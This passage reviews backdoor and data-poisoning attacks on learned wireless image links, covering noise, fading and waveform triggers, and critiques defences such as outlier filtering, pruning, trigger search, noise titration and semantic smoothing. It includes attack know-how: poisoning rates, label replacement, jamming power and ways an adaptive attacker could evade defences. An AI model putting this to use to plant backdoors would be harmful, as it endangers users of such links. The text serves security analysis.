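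Their link is a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network, but the gap seems too big for the design alone to explain. The theoretical limit for a channel with Gaussian noise is log₂(1 + SNR) bits per complex symbol, with the SNR as a plain ratio rather than in decibels. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (2018) uses this limit to judge learned links against conventional ones. At 1 dB, the limit is about 600 bits, or 75 bytes, for the whole photograph. To reach the reported 41.83 dB, the decoder would have to rebuild 3,072 pixel values from those 75 bytes with a typical error of about two grey levels.

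One possible explanation is that the signals had more power than the stated SNR implies, in which case the noise at the trigger setting would also be weaker relative to the signal than −10 dB suggests. Another explanation is that the PSNR calculation used a different pixel scale. Neither would invalidate a comparison between the poisoned and unpoisoned links, which used the same settings, but the absolute figures need an independent check.

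Even that comparison has a margin of error of a few decibels. In seven of the nine settings, the poisoned link rebuilt clean images better than the unpoisoned one, by up to 2.03 dB. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a link, so these gains probably come from differences between training runs. An owner who tested clean images would have no reason to suspect the poisoned link, but this variation could hide a real loss of half a decibel.

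### What a noise trigger adds

An unpoisoned link could also produce little more than a blur at −10 dB. By the same theoretical limit, 512 symbols can carry about 70 bits at that SNR, fewer than it takes to store nine letters of ordinary text. At −15 dB, which Wan and colleagues used in another set of experiments, they can carry about 23 bits.

The decoder can produce the attacker's picture without any of those bits, because its parameters store the picture. On ImageNet, with a very poor channel (−15 dB) as the trigger and a good channel (15 dB) for normal use, the poisoned links rebuilt the attacker's picture at a quality of 37.85 to 47.84 dB, depending on the number of symbols. They rebuilt ordinary images at 27.91 to 31.68 dB, about 1 dB below the unpoisoned links.

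At very low SNR, the receiver could have recovered little information anyway, so the backdoor's main effect is to replace a poor image with a convincing wrong one. A person can see from a blurred image that the link has failed, and a program can test for blur, but neither has a reason to discard a sharp image.

However, the wrong picture is always the same. In Wan and colleagues' hospital example, a poisoned link hides a tumour in a patient's scan, but 23 bits are too few to describe the rest of that scan. A link with this trigger would show the same stored scan for every patient, and a doctor who saw it twice might recognise it. A road camera's view would jump to the same scene whenever reception failed. Removing one object from an otherwise correct picture, as CSBA does, requires a channel that can still deliver the picture.

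The attack does more harm when the trigger is a milder channel condition. Wan and colleagues also poisoned an early convolutional link that normally works at an SNR of 20 dB, using 0 dB as the trigger. They poisoned another link that adapts to SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, using −2 dB as the trigger. Both produced the attacker's picture every time, with a quality of 34.09 and 55.74 dB respectively, and their clean quality at 20 dB stayed within 0.1 dB of the unpoisoned links. The adaptive link's trigger is only 2 dB below its working range, where an unpoisoned version would probably still deliver a recognisable picture. The results table gives the unpoisoned links' quality only at 20 dB, so it doesn't show how usable their pictures would have been under the trigger conditions.

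### Waiting for bad reception, or causing it

When the channel deteriorates on its own, the backdoor can activate without an attacker present, which makes the attack hard to trace. But the attacker then can't choose when the backdoor activates, and it may do so while the owner is testing the link. Wan and colleagues found that the backdoor stays active over a range of SNRs around the one used in training, so a test that gradually lowers the SNR would probably reveal it. They also note that when one signal goes to many receivers, the trigger may affect users the attacker didn't intend to target.

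An attacker can control when the backdoor activates by transmitting noise. The power required depends on the link's starting SNR and the SNR that triggers the backdoor. Lowering the SNR from 15 to −15 dB requires added noise that reaches the receiver with about 32 times the signal's power. Going from 20 to 0 dB takes about the same power as the signal, and going from 0 to −2 dB takes about 0.6 times as much. A jammer strong enough for the first case could already block an unpoisoned link, so the backdoor would only change what the user sees during the jamming.

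Wan and colleagues compared the noise trigger with two image triggers, the *BadNets* mark and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. They again used the early convolutional link and poisoned 1% of each batch. The noise trigger produced the attacker's picture at 34.09 dB with 100% success, compared with 20.28 dB and 93.31% for *BadNets* and 20.21 dB and 93.32% for WaNet. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise trigger's effect on every transmitted symbol, which agrees with the large likelihood ratio calculated above.

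The figures for the image triggers also fit the results of Zhou, Hu and Qian, whose visible square was close to failing at 1% on the same photographs. Oddly, though, a small mark and a warp of the whole image gave almost identical results. The two rows also have the same PSNR on clean images and almost the same spread. Unless another experiment confirms each result separately, they are closer to one comparison than two.

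### Fading as the trigger

The trigger can also be the way the signal fades. Without obstacles or reflections, every symbol arrives with the same gain. In Rayleigh fading, which is typical where buildings block the direct path, the gain varies randomly in strength and phase. In the first version of the paper, Wan and colleagues trained a link to output the correct picture over a channel without fading and the attacker's picture over a Rayleigh channel, both at an SNR of 15 dB.

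Over the Rayleigh channel, the poisoned link reproduced the attacker's picture at 45.72 dB, with a success rate of 99.64%. Noise alone did not activate the attack. When the researchers varied the SNR without fading, the success rate stayed below 10%. The output was closest to the attacker's picture at an SNR of −6 dB, where it reached 18.24 dB.

A backdoor triggered by fading harms the user much more than one triggered by strong noise, because it replaces images that would otherwise have arrived in good condition. The unpoisoned link rebuilt images at 27.08 dB over the Rayleigh channel, only 1.78 dB worse than without fading. *DeepJSCC-f* (2019), a study of learned image links with feedback, had also found that such a link can learn to handle slow Rayleigh fading without pilots or a separate estimate of the channel. Fading also occurs in normal operation, as when a car turns behind a building,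 so the backdoor would activate often and the link's owner would be more likely to discover it.

The attack was also harder to hide. In the first version, clean images lost 1.84 dB. The revised version covers CIFAR-10 under Rayleigh fading, Rician fading (which includes a direct path) and Nakagami fading set to give deeper fades than Rayleigh. In these tests, clean quality fell by about 3 to 6 dB compared with the unpoisoned links, which means the squared error doubled to quadrupled. An owner with a trustworthy benchmark would notice a loss of this size, although Wan and colleagues describe the clean quality as close to that of the unpoisoned links.

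Many receivers correct for fading by estimating the gain and dividing it out (equalisation), which removes much of what would distinguish one type of fading from another. Wan and colleagues therefore used the noise trigger on a link with equalisation. With a normal SNR of 20 dB and the trigger at 0 dB, the attack again succeeded every time, and clean quality fell by only 0.12 dB. In another test, the attacker's picture became less accurate as they withheld more of the receiver's information about the channel, but the success rate stayed high.

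### A weak waveform that misleads the receiver about one sender

The June 2026 attack by Sagduyu and colleagues on a receiver with two transmitters uses a different kind of channel trigger. Both transmitters send photographs from CIFAR-10 at the same time. Each encoder puts out 100 complex symbols, and the signals add up in the air. With the attacker's waveform, the receiver gets

y = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + hₜxₜ + n

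Here x₁ and x₂ are the two encoded images, xₜ is the trigger and n is the noise. Each h is a random gain, so the trigger goes through fading as well. The receiver passes y to four networks, an image decoder and a task classifier for each sender. The attacker wants the second sender's classifier to give a chosen label while everything else works normally.

The trigger is a fixed sequence of 100 random complex numbers. Both classifiers receive it on poisoned training steps, but the attacker replaces only the second sender's label, so only that sender's classifier learns to associate the trigger with the chosen label.

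In the paper's worked example, the trigger has a tenth of the signal's power, and the attacker poisons a tenth of the training steps. The attack's success rate stayed high over a broad range of trigger powers and poisoning rates, but fell when either was low.

A rough calculation shows why a trigger with a tenth of each sender's power can be enough. If the classifier treats both image signals as random noise, the trigger shifts the received signal by about 3.2 standard deviations when added up over 100 symbols. At a poisoning rate of 0.1, the initial odds against a trigger are 9 to 1, and overcoming them takes a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. A trained classifier can do better, because image signals have structure that random noise lacks. Fading works against the attacker, since about one trigger in ten arrives with less than a tenth of its average power.

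This attack poisons a tenth of the training steps, each with 128 images, or about 5,000 examples in each pass through CIFAR-10. Wan and colleagues' lowest setting poisons about 390. The weaker trigger and the random fading probably account for part of the difference, but Sagduyu and colleagues were not looking for the smallest number that would work.

The average losses on clean signals were small, at 0.07% in accuracy and about 0.12 dB in PSNR. These averages could hide a larger loss at the highest poisoning rates, so the paper's plots of accuracy for each setting are a useful check. Sagduyu and colleagues report that accuracy for both senders stayed close to that of the system without an attack.

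The evidence that the first sender is unaffected is incomplete. With the trigger present, the receiver gave the attacker's label to about 10% of the first sender's images, which Sagduyu and colleagues compare to random guessing. But 10% of CIFAR-10 images belong to that class, so a perfect classifier would also give them that label 10% of the time. The 10% rate shows that the trigger did not push the first sender's images towards the attacker's label. The researchers would also have to report the receiver's accuracy on those images with the trigger present to show that it still classified them correctly.

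With the second sender, the attacker wants the receiver to get the right picture but the wrong label, as in the plus-sign attack on the digit link. A person could catch the mistake by looking at the picture, but a program that acts only on the label would miss it.

### Hitting the right moment

A noise trigger doesn't need careful timing, because any stretch of strong noise looks much like any other. Sagduyu and colleagues' attack failed when the trigger's position differed between training and use because it relied on a fixed waveform, which must be timed carefully. Two aligned copies of a 100-symbol sequence match perfectly, but shifting one by even a single symbol typically reduces their correlation to about 0.1, so the shifted trigger is unfamiliar to a classifier that has learned one alignment.

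After training with random positions, the attack kept 94.60% of its perfect-timing success rate for a range of five and 91.52% for a range of ten. If the perfect-timing rate were 90%, for instance, the actual success rates would be about 85% and 82%.

A range of ten positions covers a tenth of the message. The leeway in timing this gives the attacker depends on the symbol rate. At a million symbols per second, ten symbols last 10 microseconds, in which radio waves travel 3 kilometres. It would then matter little if the attacker and the legitimate transmitters were at different distances from the receiver, and the harder task would be predicting when each message starts.

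Phase is less of a problem in this design because random gains during training rotate the trigger by random angles, so the classifier learns to recognise it at any rotation. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) similarly handles missing phase synchronisation in evasion attacks by rotating each perturbation by a random angle while designing it.

Evasion attackers can also make a waveform tolerant of timing errors without interfering with the victim's training. *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (2019) computes many perturbations, extracts the main pattern they share, and finds that this pattern still works after random shifts. The attack was designed on a substitute network and tested on a different one. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural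 Networks* (2022) used real radios. One device transmitted the perturbation while another sent and received the legitimate signals, with random delays between the two. The attack on a signal classifier was only moderately less effective than when one device sent both the perturbation and the legitimate signals.

That hardware test is encouraging for evasion attackers, but it gives little evidence of whether a backdoor's trained-in waveform would survive the same conditions. The two channel-triggered backdoors have been tested only in simulation. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) tested an evasion attack in simulation with timing offsets, frequency errors, fading and extra path loss combined. The attack still caused additional errors, but these conditions could weaken it, and the paper warns against judging an attack's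 strength without considering the environment the signals travel through. A similar test of a backdoor would have to account for how those conditions affect the image link itself.

### What a transmitter cannot change

Both triggers travel by radio, but neither attack could be set up by radio alone. In Wan and colleagues' attack, the attacker must control training to add the second channel and replace the decoder's target. The trigger acts only after encoding, so the decoder must learn to respond to it. An attacker who supplied only the receiver's software might therefore be able to plant the backdoor, although the experiments trained the encoder and decoder together. In Sagduyu and colleagues' attack, the attacker must replace one sender's label on the poisoned training steps and later needs a transmitter within range of the receiver.

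The label matters more than the waveform, because training on the waveform with correct labels would only teach the receiver to ignore it. Sagduyu and colleagues use nearly the same procedure as a defence.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, tried to carry out the poisoning in the radio hardware. They argue that relying on access to a stored dataset is often impractical because security systems may detect the intrusion, the owner may restore a clean copy, and the stored data may no longer be in raw form. Their attacker instead raises the amplitude of some signals before transmission, so that the transmitter's power amplifier distorts them. This distortion is the trigger, and the receiver records it as part of the signal.

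In simulations at an SNR of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the training signals (500 of 10,000) poisoned. Salmi and Bogucka found that the earlier phase-shift trigger needed 12% of the signals poisoned to reach the same success rate, and another digital trigger needed 15%. But their attacker also changes the labels of the distorted signals, which requires the kind of access they consider impractical, unless the attacker controls the labels before the dataset reaches its owner.

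A clean-label attack would avoid this problem. The attacker would add the trigger only to training examples that already have the desired label, hoping the network learns to associate the two. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that without a false label, nothing forces the network to use the trigger. For example, a photograph of a ship already contains enough evidence for the label "ship". According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often.

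Clean-label attacks can work. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) built an effective clean-label backdoor for image classifiers using only representative examples of the target class, and it also worked with a physical trigger. Salmi and Bogucka list several clean-label attacks on networks that classify radio signals. An attacker with only a transmitter would still have to know when a training example of the right class was being transmitted, and the victim would have to train on received signals.

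For an image decoder, the target picture serves as the label. The attacker must either replace it or get their own picture transmitted while the trigger is present.

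## Defences against poisoned training, 2024 to 2026

Yang and colleagues group backdoor defences by where they act: on the training data, the training process, the finished model or the system in use. Defences that act earlier require more control over the link. A company that trains its own link can use all four kinds, but one that buys a finished link can use only the last two. The survey by Meng and colleagues covers similar families of defence and suggests combining several of them in future work. A designer can also lower the transmit power or the number of channel uses, as Sagduyu and colleagues advised for the digit link, but this affects ordinary images too.

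### Removing outliers from the training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider a link that the operator first trains on trusted images and then retrains on images that users upload. An attacker can upload marked images with false labels, so the operator filters the uploads before retraining.

The filter relies on the encoder from the first phase, which the attacker has not been able to influence. In the experiment, the operator passes 10,000 trusted MNIST images through this encoder and averages their feature vectors to get a reference m. The operator also computes the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. An uploaded image with features v then gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

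d = √((v − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m))

This distance resembles the number of standard deviations from the average. A shift counts for more in a direction where clean images hardly vary, so a mark that changes only a few pixels can still stand out. The filter removes every image whose distance exceeds a threshold.

The test attack labels marked fours as "one", and the stated poisoning rates run from 5% to 50% of the training data. Wei and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the share of poisoned images found (recall) and the share of all images classified correctly (accuracy), but no false-alarm rate. The last column is calculated from recall and accuracy, except for the threshold set at the largest clean distance, which rejects no clean images by design.

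| Threshold | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Accuracy | Clean images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average clean distance | 5% | 100% | 96.46% | 3.7% |
| Largest clean distance | 5% | 79.54% | 99.13% | 0% |
| 98th percentile of clean distances | 10% | 100% | 99.06% | 1.0% |

Wei and colleagues recommend the 98th percentile. Losing 1% of the clean images would hardly matter to most developers, although the filter removes the most unusual images first. The largest clean distance is a poor threshold because a single odd digit determines it. That threshold misses about a fifth of the poison, which would leave about 610 marked fours in a set of 60,000 images with 5% poisoned. The smallest dose in the earlier digit experiment was 730, so the remaining poison could still matter. Wei and colleagues report how well the filter detects poison, but not how often the attack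 succeeds after a link trains on the filtered data.

The results at high poisoning rates are doubtful. At a rate of 20%, the filter with the largest-distance threshold found 79.15% of the poisoned images. The missed images would make up 4.2% of the data, so the filter's accuracy could not exceed 95.8%, but the paper reports more than 97.68%. Both figures can be right only if at most about 11% of the images were poisoned. MNIST has 5,842 training images of the digit four, so the researchers may have run out of fours to mark. The experiment therefore does not establish that the filter works when half of the data is poisoned.

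The false-alarm rates may also be optimistic. The formulas appear to set the threshold using the clean part of the data under inspection, which a real operator could not identify, although the text describes using the trusted reference images. Wei and colleagues chose the 98th percentile after seeing which thresholds caught this mark, and another mark might need a stricter one.

They did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. The filter examines features but not labels, so such an attacker could use an unmarked image of a four labelled "one", which would pass. The hidden triggers made by IHTG might also pass, because they push an image's features towards those of another ordinary picture. Zhou and colleagues made noisy target copies as a similar adaptation to a simpler filter that deletes duplicates. Of the data filters discussed so far, the reinforcement-learning detector for shared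 training comes closest to being tested against an aware attacker, because it trains on attacks designed to avoid detection.

Filtering cannot help if the attacker ran the training. It also depends on the first phase being clean, because poisoned data in that phase would affect both the encoder and the reference. Inspecting the images would not reveal a channel trigger, which leaves them unaltered.

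### Keeping the inputs and targets together

The BASS attack, which made a link output a handwritten five, relied on the transmitter holding the input images and the receiver holding the targets. In the paper describing BASS, Zhou and colleagues propose keeping both sets at the transmitter.

Training the link follows a U-shaped path. The transmitter encodes an image and sends it over the radio channel to the receiver, which runs most of the decoder and returns the intermediate result. The transmitter then runs the last layers, compares the output with the target and calculates the corrections. It sends back those the receiver needs to update its part of the network.

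This prevents an attacker from poisoning the two sets separately. If the link is only meant to reproduce its input, the transmitter could use the input itself as the target, leaving no separate target to replace. The arrangement needs a return channel, which Zhou and colleagues assume is ideal, and it adds traffic to every training step. An attacker with access to all the data at the transmitter could still create mismatched pairs if the system stores inputs and targets separately, but the owner could now compare them.

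The method does not protect against an attacker who runs the training, because that attacker can choose any target. It also would not stop the plus-sign attack on the digit link, where the image is its own target and only the label is false.

### Training the receiver to ignore a waveform

Sagduyu and colleagues propose a defence for the receiver that serves two transmitters. The attack adds a weak waveform to the received signal and replaces the second transmitter's label. In defensive training steps, the receiver gets a signal with an added waveform but is trained to produce the correct labels and images for both transmitters. These steps alternate with clean and poisoned ones, so the poisoning continues during the defence.

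After this training, the attack's success rate was close to 10%, the rate expected from random guessing, at every trigger power and poisoning rate tested. Compared with a link that was never attacked, average accuracy was higher by 0.32%, PSNR by 1.01 dB and SSIM by 9.37%. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that the added waveforms made the networks more robust in general. The extra training steps might also have helped, and training an unattacked link for the same number of steps would separate the two effects.

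The paper is less clear about what the defender must know about the trigger. It states that the defence learns from independently generated waveforms, without the attacker's exact one. But it also describes using the same process to inject the trigger, and its equations use the same symbol for both waveforms.

If the attacker and defender used the same waveform, the receiver would see it sometimes with the attacker's label and sometimes with the correct one. The averaging argument for wrong labels implies that the receiver would learn the correct label once defensive examples outnumbered poisoned ones. If the waveforms were unrelated, an ideal receiver could learn to ignore the defender's waveform and still produce the attacker's label when it received the attacker's. The timing experiment suggests that the receiver can make such fine distinctions, because the backdoor stopped working when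 its waveform arrived at an unfamiliar position. A success rate near 10% would therefore be surprising with unrelated waveforms, though a real network might not distinguish them as well as an ideal one.

Sagduyu and colleagues tested a range of powers and poisoning rates, but not an attacker who adapted the attack to the defence. Such an attacker could, for example, poison more steps or use a trigger unlike anything the defender generates. The defender must be able to influence the training, so the defence cannot prevent a supplier from delivering a poisoned receiver. A buyer could try retraining the receiver with correct labels, but the experiments did not cover this.

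### Searching a finished network for a trigger

Zhou and colleagues also propose two defences for a link that has finished training. They assume the defender controls the training and can see all the data but has no extra clean dataset. Wei and colleagues' filter, by contrast, needs thousands of trusted images.

The first defence tries to reconstruct the trigger. In an image classifier, a defender can take each label in turn and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to everything. An image decoder has no short list of possible answers to try. Zhou and colleagues instead look for a patch that makes different images look alike to the encoder. They write the altered image as

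x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · Δ

where Δ is the candidate patch and m sets how much of the original remains at each pixel. The search changes m and Δ to minimise the differences between the encoder's outputs for pairs of altered images, plus a penalty that should keep the patch small.

The printed penalty, λ‖m‖, favours large patches because it is smallest when m is close to zero, where the patch covers the whole image. All patched images are then identical, as are their encoded versions, so the search reveals nothing about the backdoor. The penalty was presumably meant to apply to 1 − m, which would favour small patches.

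Even with that correction, the search relies on the encoder dropping the rest of the image's details when the trigger is present. The encoder may do this, because the decoder only has to output the five, but the attack would also work if the encoder kept sending those details and the decoder ignored them. An attacker who ran the training could add a loss term that encourages the encoder to keep sending them. The search also assumes one fixed patch, which fits the visible square in BASS but not SemBugger's patterns, because they vary from image to image.

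The second defence is pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. Zhou and colleagues reason that the encoder preserves the content of clean images but discards the content of triggered ones, and that different neurons do each. To remove the neurons that discard content, they prune small filters from the encoder's convolutional layers. They do not prune the first layer, because that could greatly reduce quality, or the decoder, because it has to rebuild ordinary images.

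To choose the best filters to prune, a defender would need to know which images are poisoned and have their clean originals. Defenders have neither, so the method tries several pruning ratios and uses the network's activity to choose among them. Its success depends on how far ordinary and poisoned images rely on separate neurons. Wei and colleagues point out that pruning can also lower the quality of ordinary images.

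The paper's abstract reports that the defences were effective in simulation but gives no figures. The threat model doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the defences. In principle, a buyer could apply the search or the pruning to a finished link using their own images, so both might help even if an attacker ran the training. But that attacker could make the backdoor use the same neurons as the link's normal work.

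### Pruning and perturbation tests against channel triggers

Pruning the encoder cannot remove the noise-triggered backdoor made by Wan and colleagues, because only the decoder responds to that trigger.

Wan and colleagues pruned their poisoned link in a different way, deleting up to 40% of its weights, starting with the smallest. They also rounded the remaining weights to 8-bit numbers (quantisation). Engineers use both methods to fit networks onto small devices. On ImageNet, the attack success rate stayed near 100% even with the two methods combined, although the attacker's picture became less accurate.

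This shows that ordinary compression does not reliably remove the backdoor, but it is a weak test of pruning as a defence. Deleting small weights does not target the backdoor. Also, a decoder that outputs one stored picture can become much less accurate before a classifier labels that picture differently. A fairer test would prune the neurons that are active only in strong noise.

Wan and colleagues argue that several standard defences would fail, but they did not test them:

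- Neural Cleanse searches for a patch of pixels that activates the backdoor. A channel trigger has no such patch.
- Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influence a network's answer. The trigger is in the channel, so there is no suspicious part to highlight.
- Activation Clustering sorts training examples by label and looks for separate groups of network activity within each label. An image decoder has no labels to sort by.
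- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the network. Wan and colleagues expect the backdoor to share neurons with the link's normal handling of noise and fading.
- STRIP blends an input with other images and observes how the output changes. Wan and colleagues argue that changing the image does not disturb a trigger in the channel.

The first three arguments follow from the design of the attack. The argument about Fine-Pruning is a prediction that needs to be tested experimentally, especially for a link that normally works only at 15 dB and is unlikely to use neurons that respond to noise at −15 dB.

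The argument about STRIP may be too pessimistic. STRIP treats an output as suspicious if it stays the same when the input changes. When a channel trigger is present, the receiver shows the attacker's picture whatever the transmitter sends, which is the behaviour STRIP flags. However, the owner would have to run the check under the trigger condition, because a test over a good channel would not reveal the attack.

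Wan and colleagues propose a test called noise titration, in which the owner feeds increasingly strong random noise into the decoder without any image signal. An ordinary decoder produces shapeless output, while a poisoned one starts to produce the attacker's sharp picture. The owner can automate the check by running a standard image classifier on the outputs and measuring the share it labels with a confidence above 0.8. As the noise gets stronger, this share approaches 100% sooner for a poisoned decoder than for an ordinary one.

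The test needs only the finished decoder and a classifier, so a buyer can use it even when the attacker ran the training. It detects the backdoor but does not remove it. The paper compares a poisoned link with a clean one but gives no false-alarm rate over many clean links. The test would probably miss a backdoor triggered by fading, because noise alone did not activate that version of the attack.

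Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the backdoor to withstand the test, but they did not try this. For instance, the attacker might make the decoder respond only to a narrow range of noise levels, and an owner who raises the noise in large steps could miss that range. Such a backdoor would also be harder to activate in use.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called semantic smoothing against their own attack, SemBugger. It leaves the trained link unchanged. The transmitter adds random noise to the image before encoding, and the output is the average over many noisy copies:

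S(x) = average of f(x + ε)

Here f is the whole link and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel. The noise should hide a faint trigger, and the averaging should remove most of the noise from the result. The experiments use σ = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. If x′ is the image with the trigger, no pixel of the averaged output can change by more than

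√(2/(πσ²)) × ‖x′ − x‖

The last factor is the trigger's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The bound holds for any network, even if the attacker trained it and knows every parameter, because averaging over noise prevents the output from changing abruptly.

At σ = 0.25, the bound on a pixel's change is about 3.19 times the trigger's norm. A pixel between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once the norm exceeds about 0.31. Most of the triggers described so far have much larger norms.

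| Change to the image | Euclidean norm | Bound on the largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level in every value of a 32 × 32 colour photograph | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| IHTG's limit on MNIST, 0.02 per pixel | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| IHTG's limit on CIFAR-10, 0.04 per value | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Nine pixels changed from black to white | 3.0 | 9.6 |

Under this bound, even an invisible change of one grey level could alter an output pixel by up to 69% of the full range. Accounting for the fact that outputs cannot fall below 0 could halve the multiplier, but the last two triggers would still be far too large. Covering the nine-pixel patch with the published formula would require σ to exceed about 2.4, which would add enough noise to overwhelm the image.

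A second guarantee concerns only whether the attack succeeds. The system checks each noisy output for similarity to the attacker's pictures and takes a majority vote. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the clean image passes this check. The vote then remains correct for any trigger with a norm of up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With p = 0.999, R is 0.77, which covers IHTG's limit on MNIST. To cover the nine-pixel patch, the chance of failing the check would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻³³. No realistic number of trials could establish that. If 100,000 noisy copies all passed, the owner could claim an R of about 0.95 with 99.9% confidence.

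This guarantee also rules out only outputs that the check counts as the attacker's pictures, so a blank or badly damaged image would pass. The check uses the similarity threshold discussed earlier, which appears to be misprinted and, taken literally, would make the guarantee empty.

### What semantic smoothing achieved in the experiments

The measured protection was much stronger than the guarantees. Across five link designs and four datasets, the defence cut SemBugger's success rate from at least 99.9% to at most 0.89% at an SNR of 25 dB, and from at least 94% to at most 0.97% at 5 dB. Clean images lost only 0.16 to 0.49 dB compared with an unpoisoned link. A classifier attached to the MNIST links averaged 94.89% accuracy with the defence and 95.06% without it.

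The figures for clean quality are hard to explain. On CIFAR-10 with the basic JSCC link at an SNR of 25 dB, quality was 31.15 dB without poisoning, 29.05 dB with poisoning and 30.94 dB with the defence, so adding noise to the images seemingly repaired most of the damage. The defended figure was higher than the poisoned link's in all 40 combinations of dataset, link and SNR, though in one by only 0.07 dB. One possible explanation is that the defended figures come from an unpoisoned link, in which case the owner of a poisoned link would lose more quality than reported.

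Averaging may also defeat the purpose of a link designed to save bandwidth, because each copy uses the radio channel again. Noise with σ = 0.25 has an MSE of 0.0625, so a single noisy image has a PSNR of about 12 dB. On MNIST with the basic link, the defence lowered PSNR only from 36.47 to 36.19 dB, which is an increase in MSE of about 0.000015. If the link transmitted the noise like any other detail, the receiver would have to average about 4,000 copies to keep the added error that small. If the encoder discarded three quarters of the noise energy, the receiver would still need about 1,000.

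Yang and colleagues say the defence adds noise with no further processing, and they report that it takes 0.94 to 2.16 milliseconds per image on average. That would be remarkably short for thousands of transmissions. A link could work with fewer copies if it removed most of the noise itself, but the links were not trained to handle such noisy images.

The paper states that the attacker knows the system's parameters, structure and training data. However, its experiments test the defence against the original SemBugger attack, without retraining the backdoor to withstand the noise. An attacker who expected smoothing could add the same noise to the poisoned training images, so that the system learned to recognise the trigger despite the noise.

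The earlier formula for noisy triggers suggests that this would work with a visible mark. A nine-pixel patch with a norm of 3 shifts the image by 12 standard deviations of the smoothing noise. In the simplest case, when 1% of the training examples are poisoned, a shift of only about 3 standard deviations is enough for a network to recognise the trigger. IHTG's faint pattern on MNIST shifts the image by at most 2.2 standard deviations, so the noise would offer more protection and the attacker would need a higher poisoning rate.

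Semantic smoothing is still one of the few defences a buyer can apply to a link trained by someone else, because it requires control only over the input images. It would not stop a channel trigger, which reaches the signal after encoding.
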